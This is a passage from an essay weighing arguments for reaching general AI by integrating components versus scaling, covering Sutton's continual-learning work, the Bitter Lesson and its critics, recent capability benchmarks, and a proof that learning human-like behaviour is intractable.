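The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies more on a measured trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, counted in hours of a skilled person's time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If it doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 128 in a year. At the seven-month doubling time seen from 2019 to 2025, it would reach only about 52 hours. As Shapira reads the group's view, AI will take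 off around 2029, or maybe 2031.

None of these forecasts assumes that AGI will come from integration rather than scaling. The panel and the Metaculus questions specify what a system must do, and any way of building it would count. The task-length trend comes from language models running inside harnesses, so it does not separate progress in the models from progress in the harnesses. OpenAI's target is for systems of the same kind. So if AGI arrived early, that would confirm an early date, but researchers would still have to analyze the system to find out which approach had produced it.

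## Arguments for and against reaching general intelligence by integration

The forecasts don't favour integration or scaling, so the choice between them depends on the arguments. The case for integration usually rests on three premises:

1. Human thinking depends on specialised systems that work together.
2. Language models lack some of the abilities these systems provide, above all continual learning and lasting memory.
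3. Engineers can supply the missing abilities as components.

In 2025 many people added a fourth premise, that scaling had stalled and so wouldn't supply the abilities by itself. Someone could accept all four premises and still doubt the conclusion, because a system might have every part on the list and never work well as a whole. The tuning and emergence objections to Hyperon suggest this possibility.

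### Specialised systems in people

The first premise is the safest. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing parts of his brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and scored normally on intelligence tests, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He could still learn skills, such as tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising them. Memory for events, memory for skills and reasoning must therefore be at least partly separate. Molaison also needed care for the rest of his life, which suggests how much a reasoning system loses without lasting memory.

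The brain's parts are less fixed than the components in an engineer's design. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet. The brain evidently learns some of its own division of labour. A machine might need a different division, or none that a designer would recognize.

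### Why a network forgets

Javed's co-founder, Richard Sutton, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. He is probably the best-known defender of the second premise, though he doesn't side with most integration programmes. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, the host summarises his argument that language models can't learn on the job, however much companies scale them, and that continual learning will therefore require a new architecture.

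It may seem that a company could simply let the weights keep changing. A tiny network shows why this goes wrong. Suppose it predicts the month in which a client closes its books by adding up the weights that apply to that client. One weight applies to every client, and another applies only to the accountant's school. The network has learned that everyone closes in December, so the shared weight is 12 and the school's weight is 0. Then the accountant tells it that the school closes in June, month 6. The standard rule for changing a weight is

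new weight = old weight + α × (right answer − prediction) × input

where α is the step size and the input is 1 for any weight that applies. The error is 6 − 12 = −6. If α is 0.5, each weight falls by 3, to 9 and −3. The network now gives 9 − 3 = 6 for the school, which is correct. But for a bakery, which uses only the shared weight, it gives 9. The network has learned about the school and forgotten that the bakery closes in December.

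This is catastrophic forgetting on a very small scale. In a large network, each weight helps store many facts, so one correction can damage knowledge that seems unrelated to it. Javed says that the makers of Cursor, a programming assistant, avoid this by collecting data from many users and updating the model on a large batch at once. The batch keeps any single example from changing the shared weights too much. This works for things that thousands of users have in common, but it doesn't help with one school's accounts.

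Sutton would give every weight its own step size. If α is 0.01 for the shared weight and 0.99 for the school's, the same correction changes them to 11.94 and −5.94. The school still comes out at 6, and the bakery at 11.94, which is close enough to December. Nobody could set billions of step sizes by hand, so the system has to learn those too. In IDBD, an algorithm Sutton published in 1992, a weight's step size grows when its recent changes are in the same direction and shrinks when they cancel out.

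Step sizes can't solve the whole problem. If the network had no weight for this school, only one for all charities, it couldn't correct its output for the school without also changing its output for the other charities. It would first have to create a new feature. Sutton therefore adds a process that generates new features and tests whether they are useful.

Richard Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm, but his published evidence mostly concerns a related problem. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* mentions both catastrophic forgetting, in which networks overwrite what they have learned, and loss of plasticity, in which they gradually lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity by training networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish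 two new kinds of image. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th. Their algorithm, continual backprop, prevented most of the decline by replacing little-used units with fresh random ones throughout training. The result is valuable, but the researchers measured how well the network learned each new task, which doesn't show whether it still remembered the old ones.

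### Whether a component can supply continual learning

The third premise holds fairly well for memory, which harnesses already supply, but continual learning is a harder case. Javed doubts that engineers could update an existing model with Oak Lab's algorithms, because a network has to learn how to learn during its original training. He would train a new one from scratch. *The Oak Architecture*, a talk abstract, describes the design he and Sutton are pursuing, in which every component learns continually.

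If they are right, every part needs continual learning, so no team can build it separately and plug it in. This is a serious problem for the most convenient version of integration, in which engineers leave the language model unchanged and fill its gaps with other software.

A company might still freeze the large model and train a small extra network for each customer. The accountant's correction would then change some weights, but only in her own add-on. When an interviewer asked Sutton whether changing a few weights would be enough, he pointed to all the new concepts a language model forms in its initial training and said that this process should continue. Learning a closing date doesn't require a new concept, so the add-on might well be enough for the accountant. It's less likely to be enough for an assistant that has to learn an unfamiliar profession.

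### The bitter lesson

The most influential argument against designing a mind also comes from Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin".

He describes a pattern in which researchers improve a program by building their own understanding of a subject into it. The improvement satisfies them, but later it levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and a method that can use more of it overtakes theirs. For example, suppose a team's expert knowledge improves its program as much as tripling the computation would. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a rival whose method scales could catch up by waiting about 29 months.

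Sutton gives four cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened about 20 years later in Go, where learning from self-play also mattered. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, entrants that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. In computer vision, researchers wrote programs to look for edges or particular shapes, until neural networks that learned their own features did far better.

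He concludes from this that because the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects and other agents, are endlessly complicated, researchers should build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

Cyc is almost exactly what Sutton warns against. The lesson is harder to apply to programmes that design the parts of an agent and let them learn. All four of his cases are single tasks with a clear measure of success, and none tests whether one simple method could develop memory, planning and perception together.

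Go is also a mixed example. In an older set of slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton extrapolated the trend in search-based Go programs to a computer champion in 2025. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016, nine years ahead of that trend. It connected a search procedure to neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. Search and learning are the two methods Sutton recommends, but AlphaGo's designers chose how to combine them.

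### Replies from Brooks and Goertzel

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that people were still putting their intelligence into AI systems, but in different places. The best image-recognition networks of the time were convolutional, which means people had designed them to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also chose the networks' structure, planned their training, labelled millions of images, and designed special chips to run them.

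Brooks adds that building something in sometimes works better than learning everything. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign caused one network for self-driving cars to misclassify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says no person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in almost any light. The network had no built-in sense of colour like this. He concludes that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity, money and energy.

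Brooks's point about hidden human work is sound, and Sutton himself mentions that modern vision networks build in convolution. But Brooks's main example has weakened. The year after his reply, researchers at Google showed that vision transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of images, could match or beat convolutional networks given enough training images. With less data, the convolutional networks did better. Built-in knowledge helped until there was enough data and computation to replace it, as Sutton would have predicted. For a project with a limited budget, though, Brooks's advice may still be more useful than Sutton's.

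Goertzel accepts a weak form of Sutton's bitter lesson, that a method must be able to use large amounts of computation or it will lose to one that can. His team experienced this directly because OpenCog was slow. He rejects the strong form, in which more computation makes a designed architecture unnecessary. Sutton's cases are good evidence for the weak form, but supporting the strong form would require an example of a simple method that developed the structure of a whole mind by itself. Language models are the nearest candidate.

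Sutton doesn't regard them as a clean example either. He told Sequoia Capital that they support the lesson at first, because they let companies use enormous amounts of computation. He said they may illustrate the warning later, because they depend on human-written text and the internet is finite. Companies hope to get past that limit with synthetic data generated by software. Sutton calls this "a big mistake", since any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. His interviewer objected that newer self-driving companies had got good results by training mostly in simulation. Javed answered that teams of engineers had to keep correcting those simulations, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

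In the same interview, Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning are not opposed in principle. He attributes their opposition in practice to researchers who loved prior knowledge and wanted to play down learning.

### What the lesson permits

Sutton has an architecture of his own, so he can't think that all design is a mistake. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, describe an agent with four components:

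- **Perception** turns past experience into a summary of the current situation, which all the other components use.
- **Reactive policies** choose actions quickly.
- **Value functions** estimate how much reward will follow.
- **The transition model** predicts the next situation and reward.

This design is close to LeCun's, and it fits the engineering-first approach because it has distinct parts with defined connections. But all four parts may be learned, and Sutton and colleagues want the initial design to be as simple and general as possible. They give low priority to special training sets and human help because neither grows with computation. They also want the agent to learn and plan at every moment, with no separate training period.

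The slides call this "meta-design", which means designing only the general principles and algorithms and letting computation and data determine the rest. LeCun's agent mostly meets this standard, except for its hand-written cost functions. Soar's fixed decision cycle might meet it too, but the 8,000 rules of its simulated pilot would not.

The plan has 12 steps:

| Steps | What they add |
|---|---|
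| 1 and 2 | Continual learning from examples, first with given features and then with features the system finds |
| 3 to 6 | Predicting and controlling an unbroken stream of experience |
| 7 | Planning for the best average reward over time |
| 8 | A first complete prototype, which predicts only one step ahead |
| 9 | Choosing which situations to plan about |
| 10 | A second prototype, which sets itself subtasks |
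| 11 | OaK, which also replaces the parts that turn out not to be useful |
| 12 | A prototype that makes another agent, or a person, more capable |

OaK stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Suppose a kitchen robot has developed a useful feature that is high when its gripper holds a cup. OaK turns this feature into a subtask, which is to reach a situation where the feature is high without giving up too much ordinary reward. Through practice, the robot learns an option for doing so. It then learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be when the option ends and how much reward it will have collected. The robot can then plan with "pick up the cup" as one step instead of hundreds of small movements.

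The agent can build further features on top of this one and repeat the process. If a model never helps with planning, the agent eventually deletes it, along with its option and subtask, and tries another feature. Engineers therefore don't have to decide in advance that cups matter. According to The Tech (2026), Sutton said in a lecture at MIT that an agent has to get more complex while it is running, because the world is too complicated for engineers to supply the abstractions.

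Such a learned hierarchy would fill a gap in LeCun's design, which also needs to plan at several timescales, but integration would still be difficult. Sutton and colleagues write that researchers cannot build a complete system until the core abilities work, and cannot know exactly which abilities it needs until they have built it. They propose working on parts and complete systems at the same time, and accept that some effort will be wasted.

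### Results so far, and the dates

In the 2026 interview, Sutton says that step 2 may be the most important because it unlocks the rest, and Javed agrees that an algorithm for it is still missing. Sutton hopes to have one in the next couple of years. The 2022 document was "a plan for the next 5–10 years", and about four years into it an early step was still open. The steps don't have to come in order, and the group has also worked on complete architectures, but this is slower progress than one would expect if OaK were going to work by 2027.

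The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that in Oak Lab's first published tests, a neural version of IDBD learned the real pattern in noisy data, while a standard training method fit the noise. The company ran these tests itself, and they cover only one part of learning.

Sutton also claims that no AI system has learned a model of the world and then planned with it. V-JEPA 2-AC did both on real robot arms, so the claim is too strong as first stated. Javed immediately narrows it to models that use abstractions the system discovered itself. This version is easier to defend because V-JEPA 2-AC planned one small movement at a time.

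Sutton's forecast has been stable. In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*, he gives human-like AI a 25 percent chance by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. The old slides, whose Go chart ends in 2014, have the same two figures, plus a 10 percent chance that it never happens. But the odds of success by a fixed year should normally fall as time passes without it. If he originally gave a 10 percent chance to the years between the two forecasts, his 25 percent for 2030 should have dropped to 15 ÷ 90, or about 17 percent, once those years had passed. Since he still gives 25 percent, he has either become more hopeful about the remaining years or not recalculated.

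John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game Doom, founded Keen Technologies in 2022 to work on AGI, with an initial $20 million, about a fiftieth of what LeCun's company raised. When Sutton joined him in 2023, their stated aim was a "genuine AI prototype by 2030" that showed "AGI signs of life", according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023). Such a prototype could fall far short of general intelligence, but TechSpot's headline, *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*, makes the goal sound more like a forecast of AGI itself.

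Keen's most visible experiment is a robot that plays a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick, which Carmack presents in Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). He thinks researchers have grown too comfortable with simulations that pause while the program computes. The robot tests whether a program can learn in real time, but it tests only one reinforcement learner and provides little evidence about the 2030 target. Sutton and Javed left Keen in 2026 to start Oak Lab.

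Their new goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns continually on 20 watts, about the power a brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current technology but could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton supports him by calculating that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20. Over five years, the gain would be only about tenfold. Brooks reported in 2019 that some chip designers already saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip approaching 20 years. At that rate, the gain over ten years would be only about 1.4 times, and nearly all of the improvement would have to come from algorithms.

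### The claim that scaling has stalled

AI models improved faster in the year after Rufus wrote, in August 2025, that scaling was bringing diminishing returns, a view many people shared at the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one scale. Epoch's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 10 points a year between the first two models and about 16 between the last two.

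The change on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was more dramatic. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the test in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but corrections can't account for a rise of more than 90 points.

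Progress in the leading systems has not stalled. It is harder to tell whether scaling has stalled, because the companies also trained models to reason at length, used more reinforcement learning and improved the harnesses. A defender of scaling would count most of the extra training as scaling, since it applies more computation to the same kind of model. Enlarging a model while keeping everything else fixed could separate the effects, but outsiders can't run that experiment on a leading model.

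The results also don't show that scaling has filled the specific gaps described in the second premise. A model can solve a very hard problem with frozen weights and retain nothing from it the next day. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because software can check many answers automatically. The fourth premise should probably be given up in its 2025 form, but no benchmark of this kind contradicts the narrower claim that bigger models don't learn from their own experience, however well they do on tests.

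### What 475 researchers doubted

Supporters of integration often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025 in a panel report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. About two thirds of the respondents worked in universities, and about half were in North America.

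The respondents chose whether to reply, and only a small share worked at companies that train the largest models. The margin of error for a random sample of AI researchers, about four percentage points, may therefore understate the uncertainty. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague, so one respondent might take it to mean training language models on more text, while another might include reasoning models and agents with tools. The respondents answered before the results of 2026, and some might answer differently now.

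Even if the figure is right, it measures doubt about scaling, not which route the doubters prefer. Goertzel, LeCun and Sutton could all have answered "very unlikely", and so could someone who thinks AGI is impossible. A survey could support integration only if respondents chose between the alternatives to scaling or estimated each one's chance of success.

### A proof that learning is intractable

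Some doubters think that no amount of engineering will be enough in the near future. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer with ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for, all free of errors, and use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, for which

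P(the program does something a person might do) ≥ chance + ε

where ε can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly when situations get more complicated.

This is a very low standard, because the program only has to be slightly better than guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that finding it is nonetheless intractable: no method can do it in a reasonable time for every possible set of behaviours. If the work doubled with every yes-or-no fact needed to describe a situation, for example, 300 facts would require more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proof shows that a fast method would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none, so it depends on that belief being correct.

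The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected in a reply published later the same year that the proof allows the examples to follow any pattern, including ones far stranger than human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a learning method may happen to suit that structure. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and account for what each method finds easy to learn.

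This objection seems logically right to me, and language models give a practical reason to accept it because they learned from examples to continue human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that writing is only a small part of human behaviour, and they dismiss existing systems as decoys that resemble a mind. That may be true, but then the case against AGI depends on how much of human behaviour a method can learn in practice, which the proof doesn't determine.

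If the proof did apply to people, integration would only partly get around it. The theorem covers any procedure for getting the program from examples of behaviour, whether the finished program is one network or a dozen connected modules. A team could avoid the theorem by using another source of information, such as the designers' own knowledge of how minds work, which Cyc relied on, or an agent's trial and error in pursuit of reward, which OaK relies on.

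In *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021), Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues argued that inferring the human mind's architecture from behaviour, as some designers hope to do, is also intractable, even with unlimited data. But this result is also about the general problem, and researchers can get information from brain scans, brain injuries and failed designs that behaviour alone would not give them.
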